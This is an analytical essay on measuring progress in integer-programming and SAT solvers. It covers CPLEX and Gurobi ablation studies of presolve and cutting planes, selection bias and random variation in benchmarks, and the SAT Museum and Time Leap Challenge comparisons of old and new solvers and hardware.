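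The two records are linked because an integer-programming solver spends much of its time solving LPs. The 5.5-fold speedup with CPLEX 3.0, which made up 17 percent of the integer-programming gain up to 2007, measured on a log scale, came from better LP software. LP speedups largely stopped after 2004, so later gains had to come mainly from exploring fewer nodes. Koch and colleagues found that the old solvers needed no branching for 2 of their 339 problems, and the new ones for 25. The lack of LP progress also leaves some integer programs unsolved. Bixby estimated in 2012 that slow LPs block about 2 percent of real integer programs. According to his 2015 slides, Gurobi 6.5 solved 75 percent of the company's 3,550 test models within 30,000 seconds. It found no solution of any kind for 107 models, 54 of them because of LP difficulties.

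### Since 2020

More recent evidence consists mostly of rankings. Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University maintains public benchmarks that compare current solvers on the same machine, and newcomers have done very well in them. COPT, from the Chinese company Cardinal Operations, could not solve integer programs until May 2021. In the latest standings in Huang and colleagues' 2026 survey, it leads the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, followed by two solvers from Huawei, OptVerse and TAYLOR. The open-source programs HiGHS and SCIP also perform well, and the survey lists SCIP among the fastest open-source solvers for integer programs. According to *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* (2025), modern solvers find optimal solutions within seconds for problems that were out of reach a decade earlier.

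These rankings don't extend the series of speedups, because they compare different programs at one date, and a solver can become twice as fast without moving up a place. The newcomers do show how quickly a well-funded team can catch up with decades of improvements. Gurobi did so earlier, with a first release in 2009 that roughly matched CPLEX 11.0, although Gurobi's founders included the creator of CPLEX. However, MIPLIB 2017 is public, and a solver tuned to its 240 benchmark problems may do less well on a customer's own models.

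The largest change in method since 2020 has been in linear programming (LP), where researchers have begun to use graphics processors (GPUs). Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them in 2020. GPUs are good at performing the same operation on many numbers at once, but the sparse linear algebra in the simplex and barrier methods doesn't suit them. Researchers therefore turned to a different algorithm, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, whose steps are easier to run in parallel. According to Huang and colleagues, a program based on it, cuPDLP-C, has reached the top of Mittelmann's LP benchmark and shows clear advantages on extremely large LPs. It was 50 percent faster than the original version, which was written in another programming language.

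These results are hard to compare with the older ones. The new method is attractive largely because of the hardware it runs on, and the old solvers can't run on a GPU, so we can't separate the gain from the algorithm and the gain from the hardware by running both on the same machine. GPU-based solvers also usually stop at a looser tolerance, around one part in ten thousand, which generally shortens the run. Bixby's LP timings, by contrast, included the extra work of converting each barrier solution into the exact corner-point form that branch and bound needs to restart quickly at the next node.

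GPUs have so far helped much less with integer programming itself. Each node of the search tree can require a different calculation, while GPUs are designed to repeat the same one thousands of times. In 2023, Gurobi gave this as a reason for not using GPUs, and in 2026 Huang and colleagues still considered them less practical for integer programs than for LPs. Ordinary multi-core processors have a related limitation, because they let a solver explore more nodes at the same time, while most of the newer techniques aim to reduce the number of nodes it has to explore.

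## Switching off one component of an integer-programming solver at a time

Ablation, which switches off one component at a time, can separate the effects of changes that a new release bundles together. The developers of CPLEX published several rounds of such tests between 2004 and 2013. *Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming* (Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues, 2014) reports that those tests found presolve and cutting planes contribute by far the most to modern solvers. In the paper's own experiments with Gurobi, switching off presolve made the solver about three times slower, but switching off any one of four techniques within presolve made it only 2 to 17 percent slower.

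### Cutting planes and presolve matter most

*1000X MIP Tricks* (Bixby, 2012) gives a speedup for each main component of CPLEX 6.5, the 1998 release. The test used 78 models that earlier versions could not solve but version 6.5 solved in under 1,000 seconds.

| Component | Speedup | Share of the six, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting planes | 33.3× | 50% |
| Presolve | 7.7× | 29% |
| Choice of branching variable | 2.7× | 14% |
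| Presolve at the nodes | 1.3× | 4% |
| Heuristics | 1.1× | 1% |
| Probing during dives | 1.1× | 1% |

Probing means tentatively fixing a variable to see what follows, and a dive is a quick descent down one branch of the search tree. Bixby doesn't explain in his slides how he measured the speedups, but he presumably switched off each component in turn. If so, the shares are only a rough guide, because the components interact. The six factors multiply to about 1,090, but switching off all six could slow the solver by a much larger or smaller factor.

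The choice of models also inflates the numbers. The 78 models are the ones on which version 6.5 succeeded and its predecessors failed, so they favour whatever was new in version 6.5. The figure of 33.3 therefore measures how much cuts help on models that the old solver was poorly equipped to solve. On Bixby's full library, the whole 1998 release brought a speedup of a little over ten, so cutting planes alone can't have brought a 33-fold speedup there.

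Later tests ranked the components in the same order but measured different slowdowns. In *Progress in computational mixed integer programming*, Bixby and Rothberg (2007) found that switching off presolve before the search made CPLEX about ten times slower, and that only switching off cutting planes slowed it more. Achterberg and colleagues found that the same change to presolve slowed Gurobi 5.6.3 by a factor of 3.1. Achterberg and Wunderling had measured a larger slowdown for CPLEX 12.5, but they had also switched off presolve at the nodes of the search tree.

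The two tests used different solvers, models and rules for choosing the models, so the drop from 10 to 3.1 doesn't show that presolve became less important. The ranking of the components is more reliable than any of the factors, and it agrees with Bixby, who wrote in 2002 that cuts and presolve alone often turn an unsolvable model into a straightforward one.

People working on the products ran all of these tests, often with models that outsiders can't obtain. SCIP offers a partial check because its code is public. In *Empirical Analysis of Solving Phases in Mixed Integer Programming*, Hendel (2014) tested five components of SCIP 3.1: branching rules, the order in which the solver explores nodes, heuristics, cutting planes, and presolve at the nodes. He concluded that all five are important, whereas heuristics and node presolve have little effect in Bixby's table.

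Part of the disagreement may arise because the tests measure success differently. Hendel divides a run into three phases: finding a feasible plan, improving it until it is optimal, and proving that nothing better exists. Bixby's speedups seem to cover the whole run, including the proof. Suppose a heuristic finds the best plan after a minute instead of an hour, and the proof takes a day either way. The total time falls by only 4 percent, but a user who doesn't need the proof gets the plan sixty times sooner. A speedup of 1.1 for heuristics probably understates their value to that user.

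Hendel also built a version of SCIP that changes its settings from one phase of solving to the next. It reduced solving time by up to 11 percent on a set of hard models and solved three more of them. Part of that gain depends on when the solver uses each component, so switching off cuts or heuristics altogether would not reveal that part.

### Grouping models by difficulty

Easy models dilute the results of an ablation, so researchers report hard models separately. Picking the hard models by the old solver's running time biases the comparison. For example, suppose two equally good solvers each take either 5 or 20 seconds on any model, depending on luck, and four models cover the possible combinations of times.

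| | Old solver | New solver | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 s | 5 s | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 s | 20 s | ¼ |
| Model 3 | 20 s | 5 s | 4 |
| Model 4 | 20 s | 20 s | 1 |

If "hard" means the old solver took at least 10 seconds, only models 3 and 4 qualify. Their speedups of 4 and 1 have a geometric mean of 2, so the new solver appears twice as fast. If "hard" means the new solver took at least 10 seconds, models 2 and 4 qualify, and the old solver appears twice as fast.

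Achterberg and colleagues present their results much as Achterberg and Wunderling did, but avoid this by using the slower of the two times to decide which models qualify. In the example, models 2, 3 and 4 then qualify, and their geometric mean is 1, which is correct. The rule treats both solvers alike, so luck can't favour either one on average.

The 528-fold speedup of CPLEX 8.0 on the models that were slowest for version 5.0 did not follow this rule. Luck alone could hardly produce a factor that large, but it must have added something. Bixby's 78 models are a more extreme case, because he chose only models that the old versions failed to solve and the new one solved quickly.

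Even the fair rule adds models to the test group when one version really is slower. In the Gurobi tests, the main group contains models that at least one version solved within 10,000 seconds and that took the slower version at least 10 seconds. It has 1,067 models in the test without presolve, but only 871 in the test of a minor presolve technique. Gurobi normally solves most of the extra models in a few seconds, and they became hard only because presolve was missing.

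The effect is stronger among the hardest models, where the slower version took at least 1,000 seconds. Switching off presolve slows this group by a factor of 4.9, against 1.58 across all 2,930 models. The group has 486 models in the presolve test but about 200 in the tests of minor techniques, so more than half of the 486 must be there because they ran without presolve. Presolve may well help hard models more, but the slowdown in this group would be somewhat larger even if it didn't, because the grouping selects models that presolve helps.

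Timeouts, by contrast, make the slowdown figure of 3.1 too low, because without presolve Gurobi failed to finish 289 of the 1,067 models that it could otherwise solve. Presolve also hurt performance on some models: 11 could be solved only without it, and 294 ran at least 10 percent faster without it. The test may undercount such models, since the researchers included only models that some Gurobi release had already solved within the time limit, and those releases presumably had presolve on.

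### Inside presolve

Presolve is itself a collection of techniques. The simplest look at one constraint at a time. The Gurobi tests concentrated on "multi-row" reductions, which combine several constraints and take longer to run. Four of them are on by default:

- Parallel-row detection finds constraints that are multiples of one another and drops the redundant ones.
- Non-zero cancellation subtracts a multiple of an equation from another constraint so that fewer variables appear in it, which makes many later calculations faster.
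- Clique merging combines several constraints of the form "at most one of these" into a single stronger one.
- Bound and coefficient strengthening uses some constraints to tighten the numbers in others.

As an example of the last of these, suppose a problem includes the constraint 3x + y ≤ 4, where x is 0 or 1 and y can be anything from 0 to 4. If other constraints imply that y never exceeds 2, the solver can replace this constraint with x + y ≤ 2. Both versions limit y to 1 when x is 1, and neither lowers its limit of 2 when x is 0. But the old version allows the fractional point x = ⅔, y = 2 in the LP relaxation, and the new one excludes it.

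The table below shows the effect of switching off each technique. The slowdown column covers the main group of models described above, and the other columns cover all the models. A model counts as affected if the LP algorithm's total number of steps changed at all.

| Switched off | Slowdown | Models affected | At least 10% slower | At least 10% faster | Extra timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
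| All presolve before the search | 3.10× | 83% | 1,166 | 294 | 278 |
| All multi-row reductions | 1.31× | 61% | 606 | 384 | 37 |
| Bound and coefficient strengthening | 1.17× | 56% | 494 | 404 | 16 |
| Clique merging | 1.13× | 40% | 347 | 263 | 17 |
| Non-zero cancellation | 1.05× | 40% | 293 | 240 | 11 |
| Parallel-row detection | 1.02× | 47% | 363 | 303 | 4 |

On a log scale, the multi-row reductions account for about a quarter of presolve's effect on running time. Much of their benefit comes from reducing the time spent on each node, whereas presolve as a whole helps mostly by shrinking the search tree. Turning off all presolve multiplied the number of nodes by 2.6 and the running time by 3.1. Turning off only the multi-row reductions increased the number of nodes by 12 percent and the running time by 31 percent.

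Some of the older techniques matter more. Aggregation uses an equation to remove a variable. If x + y = 10, for instance, the solver can replace y with 10 − x everywhere. According to a reply on Gurobi's support forum, in *How do Precrush and AggFill/Aggregate affect variables*, the average slowdown without aggregation is more than 40 percent. The reply refers to a fuller account of Gurobi's presolve, *Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming*, by Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues (2016). If the figure is comparable with those in the table, aggregation contributes more speedup than all the multi-row reductions together, and about 30 percent of presolve's total on a log scale. The solver version and the group of models could differ, though, so the figures may not be comparable.

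Even within presolve, techniques contribute unevenly. Reaching a factor of 3.1 would take 23 techniques contributing 5 percent each, or seven contributing 17 percent each. Presolve seems to combine a few moderate contributions with many small ones.

### Random variation between runs

When the developers switched off parallel-row detection, 303 models became at least 10 percent faster, even though removing a duplicate constraint should do no harm. Such changes are mostly due to performance variability, the chance variation in speed that Koch and colleagues exposed by shuffling the rows and columns of their test problems.

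Variability makes small gains hard to detect. Suppose two equivalent versions of a solver typically differ by a factor of two on any one model, in either direction. By chance, the average would be off by about 7 percent over 100 models, and by about 4.5 percent over 240 models, the size of the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set. A researcher would need about 4,800 models to distinguish a real gain of 2 percent from no gain with the usual confidence. The Gurobi tests should be less noisy than this example, because on about half of the models the solver took exactly the same path with and without parallel-row detection.

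The counts in the table are another check on the 2 percent figure for parallel rows. If the technique made no difference, each of the 666 models whose time changed noticeably would be as likely to get faster as slower. A split as uneven as 363 to 303 would then occur only about 2 percent of the time, so the technique probably does help. How much it helps is less certain, since the solver was 3 percent faster without it on the models that took at least 1,000 seconds.

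The evidence is stronger for clique merging and bound strengthening. Their effects are several times larger, and switching off either one slowed the solver in every difficulty group. Switching off non-zero cancellation slowed the solver by 5 percent overall but made it 1 percent faster on the hardest models. That group has only about 200 models, so chance could easily explain the reversal.

Hendel uses statistical tests to separate improvements from this kind of noise. Without them, developers can mistake chance results for progress. Suppose a team tries 100 changes that do nothing, each measurement has a random error of about 2 percent, and the team keeps every change that seems to gain at least that much. About 16 would pass, with an average apparent gain of 3 percent. Multiplying those gains together would give an apparent speedup of about 60 percent, but a comparison on new models would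 show none. Gurobi's measured speedups of around 1.9 times per release are too large to come mainly from keeping lucky results, but a long list of 2 percent improvements is weak evidence that each one is real.

### Components that can replace each other

Ablation can miss a component's value completely if another component does the same job. An example that can be worked out exactly involves choosing among projects when any two in the same group conflict. If a group has three projects, the constraints are

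x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1,

with each variable 0 or 1. At most one project in a group can go ahead, but the LP relaxation can take half of each, for a total of 1½. Now suppose there are twenty separate groups and the goal is to choose as many projects as possible. The LP gives 30, and the true answer is 20. Branch and bound has to settle the groups one at a time, and the number of nodes doubles with each one. Even if the solver already has a plan with 20 projects, proving that it is the best takes 1,048,575 nodes.

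The constraint x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 for each group makes this search unnecessary, because the LP then gives 20 immediately. A solver can find that constraint in at least three ways:

- Clique merging produces it during presolve.
- A clique cut adds it later, using much the same method.
- A zero-half cut gets there by arithmetic. Adding the three original constraints gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 3, halving gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1½, and the right side rounds down to 1.

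When all three components are on, switching off any one of them leaves the search tree the same size, so each gets a factor of 1. Switching off all three makes the tree a million times as large.

Bixby's slides list eleven families of cuts for Gurobi, including clique and zero-half cuts. Testing these families one at a time is likely to understate the effect of cutting planes as a group, so all cuts together could have a very large effect even if each family has a modest one.

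The four multi-row reductions, by contrast, seem to do mostly different jobs. If they could often substitute for one another, switching off all four would slow the solver much more than the separate slowdowns suggest. Across models of every difficulty, switching them off one at a time slowed the solver by 1, 2, 4 and 5 percent, which compounds to about 12 percent. Switching off all four together slowed it by 10 percent, and the small difference could come from rounding.

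Presolve and cuts are more likely to overlap. The lecture slides *Presolve and Cutting Planes* (2009) describe both as ways to remove fractional solutions by adding or replacing constraints. Presolve rewrites the model before the search, while a cut is generated to exclude a particular LP solution.

Presolve can also interfere with cuts. Another multi-row technique deletes equations that follow from other equations. Gurobi uses it for linear programs but leaves it off by default for integer programs, because turning it on with cuts enabled made the solver 5 percent slower there. The search trees also grew by 6 percent, so the time spent looking for such equations was not the cause. Achterberg and colleagues suspect that the cut routines, which build new cuts by combining constraints, sometimes need a deleted equation and fail to reconstruct it from the remaining ones.

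### Loss today and gain on arrival

An ablation measures how much performance a finished solver loses when one technique is switched off. People who study progress usually want to know how much the technique added when it was introduced, which can be larger or smaller than that loss.

Later techniques may duplicate part of what an older one does. If a presolve rule made solvers four times faster in 1995, and a family of cuts added in 2005 had nearly the same effect, switching off the rule today might slow the solver by only 10 percent. The ablation would correctly measure the rule's effect on today's solver, but it would greatly understate how much the rule helped users in the ten years before the cuts existed.

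An ablation can also overstate a component's contribution, because developers tune the rest of the solver to work with that component. Gurobi keeps redundant equations in integer programs, possibly because its cuts make use of them. If it had no cuts, its developers might delete those equations and would probably change many other settings too. Switching off the cuts leaves the rest of the solver tuned for them, so it is likely to be slower than the best solver developers could build without cuts.

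An ablation can't measure some contributions, such as faster LP solving. Branch and bound needs an LP solver at every node, so no one can switch the LP solver off, and the LP algorithm is not among the six components in Bixby's table. Yet one of CPLEX's largest speedups between versions, the step to 3.0, came from better LP software. Faster LP solving also helped make cuts practical, because a solver has to solve the LP again after each round of cuts, but an ablation counts all of that benefit toward the cuts.

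To measure a technique's historical contribution directly, a researcher would have to add only that technique to a solver from the time it appeared.

### A few large categories, each with many parts

Cutting planes and presolve, two of Bixby's six components, account for about four fifths of the total effect on solver performance, measured on a log scale. Within those two components, the effect looks much more spread out. Cutting planes include eleven families of cuts, and presolve includes a long list of techniques. In the Gurobi tests, no multi-row technique accounted for more than about 14 percent of presolve's effect.

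Bixby calls some still lower-level components tricks, which do almost nothing for most models but speed up a few enormously. One trick removes overlap between branches. Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a variable b that is 0 or 1 decides which of them may be positive: x ≤ 10b and y ≤ 10(1 − b). When the solver splits on b, x = y = 0 is possible on both sides, so it may search the same solutions twice. The trick prevents this by requiring x ≥ 1 on the side where b = 1. This kind of overlap occurred in 35 of 510 test models, and the median improvement on those was about 1 percent, but the solve time for one model, neos859080, fell from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.01 seconds.

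Another trick compares remainders. Bixby's example is to minimise x + y subject to 1913x + 1867y = 3,618,894, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers. Comparing remainders after division by 1913 shows that y must equal 1009 + 1913z for some whole number z. Substituting this into the equation gives x + 1867z = 907. The only non-negative solution has z = 0, so x is 907 and y is 1009. Without this step, the search took 1,942 nodes. The trick applies to fewer than 3 percent of models, but it cut the time for one customer-style model from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.05 seconds.

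Because of tricks like these, a single model can noticeably change an average. The change in neos859080 is a speedup of at least a million times. In a set of 510 models, it raises the geometric mean by 2.7 percent. In a set of 78, the number in Bixby's test of CPLEX 6.5, it would raise the mean by 19 percent, which is more than he reports for heuristics. Achterberg and colleagues reduce this effect by adding one second to every running time before comparing them, which lowers the speedup from a million to about 9,900. That would still raise the average of a 78-model set by about 12 percent.

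Bixby writes that many tricks are easy to find just by staring at models, and often easy to apply. A competitor can then copy them. On a problem with a single constraint and 100 variables, Gurobi 4.6 took 0.06 seconds because it detected the special structure and switched to a different algorithm. CPLEX 12.3 took 671 seconds on the same problem and CPLEX 12.4 took 2.36 seconds, a 284-fold speedup between consecutive versions on a kind of model that most users will never have.

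## Old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers

Bixby could only calculate how new integer-programming software would perform on an old computer, but Fichte and colleagues ran this kind of test for SAT. They put three new solvers on a computer from 1999 and three old solvers on a computer from 2019, and the two combinations performed about equally well. They call this a Time Leap Challenge and took the idea from Sebastian Stiller's thought experiment about integer programming.

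### The Time Leap Challenge

The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003). The new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019), which had won that year's SAT Race. All six use clause learning. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory, and the new one had 3 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 128 GB of memory. On both machines, each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each problem.

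Standard problems from the early 1990s were too easy, because Glucose solved almost all of them in less than a second on modern hardware, and some recent competition problems were too large to run on the old Pentium at all. Fichte and colleagues therefore used an existing collection of 200 problems from competitions in 2009 and 2012. This choice excludes problems that only a computer with a large memory can handle, so the comparison misses part of what better hardware has contributed.

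The old team was also limited to solvers that still worked. BerkMin, another strong solver from the early 2000s, would not run on a modern operating system, and the source code of siege seems to be lost.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | 26.3% | 40.0% |
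| *Virtual best of the old solvers* | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | 46.8% | 95.5% |
| *Virtual best of the new solvers* | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The new solvers won eight of the nine one-on-one comparisons. (The paper counts seven, apparently missing MapleSat19's 77 to 76 win over Grasp.) But the virtual best solvers tied at 124. The old solvers complement each other more, so combining them adds 31 problems to the best individual result, compared with 18 for the new solvers. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have been at least as important for SAT solving as better hardware.

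### Better software gains more from better hardware

Switching from old to new solvers raised the average share of problems solved by about 20 percentage points on the old computer and about 55 on the new one. Switching to the new computer added about 14 points for the old solvers and 49 for the new ones. Upgrading both raised the share from 26 to 95.5 percent, compared with about 61 percent if the gains from upgrading each alone had added up.

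How much of the progress came from software therefore depends on whether the software or the hardware improvement is counted first. Of the total gain of 69 points, software accounts for 20 if it is counted first and 55 if it is counted second. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives 38 points to software and 31 to hardware. The new solvers on the new computer solved between 188 and 195 of the 200 problems, which left little room for improvement, so the combined gain might have been larger on a harder collection.

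Individual solvers differed far more than one would expect from the averages. MapleSat19 solved 77 problems on the old computer and 195 on the new one, while Grasp solved 73 and 76. MapleSat19 solved more problems than any other solver on the new computer, but on the old one it solved fewer than MiniSat, a solver from 2008, which solved 84. Lingeling, another widely used solver, got worse on the old computer, from 87 problems solved by its 2013 version to 70 by its 2019 version.

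Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's poor result on the old computer. They suspected that its advanced data structures, its rules for learning clauses and restarting the search, and its heavy tuning for modern hardware all contributed.

Another possible reason is that a slow computer has the same effect as a short time limit. Koch and colleagues measured a hardware speedup of about 20 between a faster Pentium III and a modern desktop processor. If the Xeon had a similar advantage, 900 seconds on the old machine would be equivalent to about 45 seconds on the new one. A solver that spends its first minute on work that helps only later would do badly under such a limit, even if none of its code was tuned for modern processors. Comparing the solvers after 45 seconds on the Xeon would help distinguish between these explanations.

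### Wrong answers from old solvers

Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, call the experiment "bogus", mainly for this reason. Both zChaff and Grasp reported that an unsolvable problem had a solution, and zChaff did so within 0.1 seconds without making any guesses. The experiment counted such answers as solved problems.

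Biere and colleagues found nine more discrepancies for the old solvers on the new computer and seven for the software team on an old Sun computer, which Fichte and colleagues had used as a point of reference. Biere and colleagues argue that correcting the errors would make the new software look much better. They don't give a corrected table, but the old solvers' count of solved problems could easily fall enough to break the tie at 124. They also object that the challenge used few solvers and a small, uncommon set of problems.

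Errors like these are common in old programs. Biere and colleagues found that several old solvers had fixed limits on the length of a line or clause and cut off anything beyond them without warning, so they worked on a different formula from the one in the file. zChaff also had bugs that appeared only on 64-bit computers.

### Thirty years of winners on one machine

Biere and colleagues had started collecting old solvers for their museum in 2019. They wanted to refute the claim by Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who created the Grasp solver, that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades.

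The collection contains most winners of the SAT Competition, held regularly since 2002, the winner of an earlier contest in 1992, and historically important solvers such as Grasp. Biere and colleagues repaired the old programs so that they would compile with modern compilers, then ran all the solvers on identical computers from 2016 with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. After the repairs, no two solvers gave contradictory answers. The first edition used problems from six competition years between 2002 and 2022.

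Two later talks extended the results. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) added the winning solver and the problems from the 2023 competition. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) added 5,355 problems from a special anniversary track held in 2022. The table shows how many problems some of the solvers finished.

| Solver | 2011 problems (300) | 2019 problems (400) | 2023 problems (400) | Anniversary, satisfiable | Anniversary, unsatisfiable | Anniversary, total (5,355) |
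|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 2 | 15 | 482 | 313 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 32 | 87 | 910 | 805 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 125 | 48 | 62 | 1,071 | 1,071 | 2,142 |
| SatELite-GTI (2005) | 156 | 135 | 110 | 1,262 | 1,336 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 178 | 141 | 1,517 | 1,510 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 203 | 187 | 176 | 1,538 | 1,932 | 3,470 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 217 | 217 | 181 | 1,657 | 1,913 | 3,570 |
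| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 258 | 220 | 1,860 | 2,026 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 251 | 223 | 1,932 | 2,021 | 3,953 |

Newer solvers solve more problems in every collection, with minor exceptions. Biere and colleagues describe the progress as slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years.

The anniversary problems show this most clearly, because there are so many of them. The record rose from 865 problems solved, by a solver from 1995, to 3,953. Five solvers account for 73 percent of that increase: Chaff raised the record by 850 problems, BerkMin by 427, SatELite-GTI by 456, MiniSat (2008) by 327 and Kissat by 183. Kissat's gain is the smallest, but fewer problems remained unsolved by 2020. Each of the five gains equals 11 to 19 percent of the number of problems that the previous record holder had failed to solve. No other solver in the series gained more than 7 percent.

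Some of the jumps depend on the choice of problems. Biere and colleagues see a clear jump around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before the search, but they call the next one inconsistent. It comes in 2016 on older collections and in 2019 on the 2021 and 2022 problems. MapleCOMSPS, the 2016 winner, solves 30 more of the 2019 problems than Lingeling, a solver from 2014, but only five more of the 2023 problems.

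Looking only at winners also makes some steps appear more sudden than they were. CaDiCaL, which came second in 2019, solves 3,784 of the anniversary problems, 81 more than that year's winner. It therefore already provided nearly half of the gain that its successor, Kissat, achieved in 2020.

The totals also don't show that the kind of problem that benefited changed. To solve a satisfiable formula, a solver must find one assignment that works, whereas for an unsatisfiable one it must prove that none exists. From MiniSat (2008) to Lingeling (2014), solvers gained 422 unsatisfiable problems and only 21 satisfiable ones. From Lingeling to Kissat-MAB (2021), they gained 394 satisfiable problems and only 89 unsatisfiable ones. The total grew by a similar amount in both periods, but the growth came from two quite different advances.

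Whether these results refute Sakallah and Marques-Silva depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Solvers kept improving after BerkMin, raising the record on the anniversary problems by 85 percent. But Chaff nearly doubled the record in 2001, and no later solver raised it by more than 25 percent. Since 2008, no solver has raised it by much more than 5 percent.

Progress in the competitions may not carry over to other uses either. Biere and colleagues report that Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the winners from 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT and found an improvement over MiniSat in only two families of problems. A MaxSAT program tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible, calling the SAT solver many times on related formulas. But CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin on another task with repeated calls, finding the variables that have the same value in every solution.

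### Why a count is not a speedup

Kissat-MAB solves about five times as many anniversary problems as Grasp, but it isn't five times as fast. The number solved depends on how many problems lie just beyond the time limit. Suppose a new solver and a new computer each make every run ten times faster, and the limit is 1,000 seconds. The old solver on the old computer takes less than 1,000 seconds on two of ten problems, 5,000 seconds on one, and 50,000 seconds on each of the other seven.

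| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solver | 2 solved | 3 solved |
| New solver | 3 solved | 10 solved |

The new solver solves one more problem than the old one on the old computer and seven more on the new computer, although it is exactly ten times faster on both. A uniform speedup like this could explain some of the dependence between software and hardware in the Time Leap Challenge, but it can't explain why MapleSat19 ranked below MiniSat on one computer and above it on the other. The relative speed of those two solvers must vary with the problem or the machine.

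The number of problems solved can also stay the same even when solvers get faster. The 2019 and 2022 winners each solved 80 of the 100 problems from the 2002 competition, but the 2019 winner took a total of 29,251 seconds on its 80 and the 2022 winner took 23,532, about a fifth less.

The individual running times wouldn't give a reliable speedup factor either, because Grasp fails on 85 percent of the anniversary problems, as often as CPLEX 1.2 did in Lodi's comparison.

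### How the choice of problems favours new solvers

The SAT Competition chooses its problems in a way that works against old solvers. Its 2026 rules require each main-track team to submit 20 new problems, at least ten of which should take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This makes the competition more informative for current solvers, but it filters out problems that are easy for old software and keeps those that a new solver can handle.

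Teams can also submit problems that suit their own techniques. The effect was unusually large in 2023, when the winner was SBVA-CaDiCaL, a version of CaDiCaL that adds new variables to make formulas shorter. Biere and colleagues ran it against the previous year's winner on seven collections:

| Problems from | 2002 | 2011 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 winner | 80 | 249 | 256 | 277 | 290 | 281 | 232 |
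| 2023 winner | 79 | 235 | 247 | 254 | 274 | 272 | 285 |

The 2023 winner is far ahead on the 2023 problems and behind on all the others. The original CaDiCaL from 2019 solves 256 of the 2023 problems, more than the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Biere and colleagues suggest that several teams had pursued the same techniques and submitted problems that suit them, such as hard combinatorial puzzles. The 2023 problems alone show a 23 percent increase in one year, while the anniversary problems show a slight decline.

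A second bias comes from tuning, because developers test new ideas on past competition problems. The 2022 winner was based on the 2021 winner, and its developers had access to the 2021 problems. It solves 290 of those problems, while the 2021 winner solves 284. On the 400 problems from 2022, which were new to both teams, the 2022 winner solves 281 and the 2021 winner solves 284. The improvement disappears on unseen problems, though a difference of three could easily be chance.

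The Time Leap Challenge has the same weakness. According to Fichte and colleagues, developers had widely used its 200 problems to tune solvers. The new solvers could have benefited from that tuning, but the old ones were finished years before the collection existed.

Neither bias is likely to explain the whole 30-year trend. Laurent Simon, one of the founders of the modern competition, had suggested that newer solvers might not look better on the 2011 problems, which different organisers had selected. The museum's results show much the same progress on those problems as on other years' problems. New solvers also do far better on the 2002 problems, and Biere and colleagues think recent tuning to those problems is unlikely. They acknowledge a stake in the result, since all of them have taken part in the competition or organised it, and Biere developed several of the solvers.

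### The competitions of 2024 to 2026

Recent competitions rank solvers by a score called PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) lists a new version of Kissat as the main-track winner. It solved 306 of 400 problems, and the runner-up solved 290. Their scores were 2,788 and 3,435 seconds. The runner-up's score is 23 percent higher, but that doesn't measure the difference in speed, because the winner's 94 unsolved problems, counted at 10,000 seconds each, make up 84 percent of its score.

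*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 problems and the runner-up 321. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a post by a research group that competed in other tracks, reports that the 2026 main-track winner solved 276 problems. That solver combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries in a formula.

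These three numbers do not show a trend, because the problems and the computers changed each year. In 2025, solvers had 30 GB of memory instead of the 128 GB that developers were used to, and several runs crashed. For 2026, the organisers moved to another cluster, and SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists a planned 300 to 600 problems. Someone would have to run the new winners on the old collections to extend the museum's series.

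Most of the leading solvers now also share code. All three winners are versions of Kissat, and the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a page by Kissat's developers, describes the 2024 runners-up as descendants of earlier versions. In 2026 the competition gave Biere an award for open-source solvers that many winners have been based on. The difference between first and second place therefore often measures the effect of changes to the same program, so comparing the two is closer to an ablation than comparing Grasp with Chaff would have been.

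The 2026 results also show that extra hardware can add little for a modern solver. SAtRes entered the same program, mallob-quick, in two tracks. It solved 300 problems with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds, which is five times as much total processor time. A single core running five times longer might have gained more, because dividing a search among 800 cores wastes some of their work and the shorter time limit rules out problems that can't be divided well.

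## What clause learning and later techniques each add to SAT solvers

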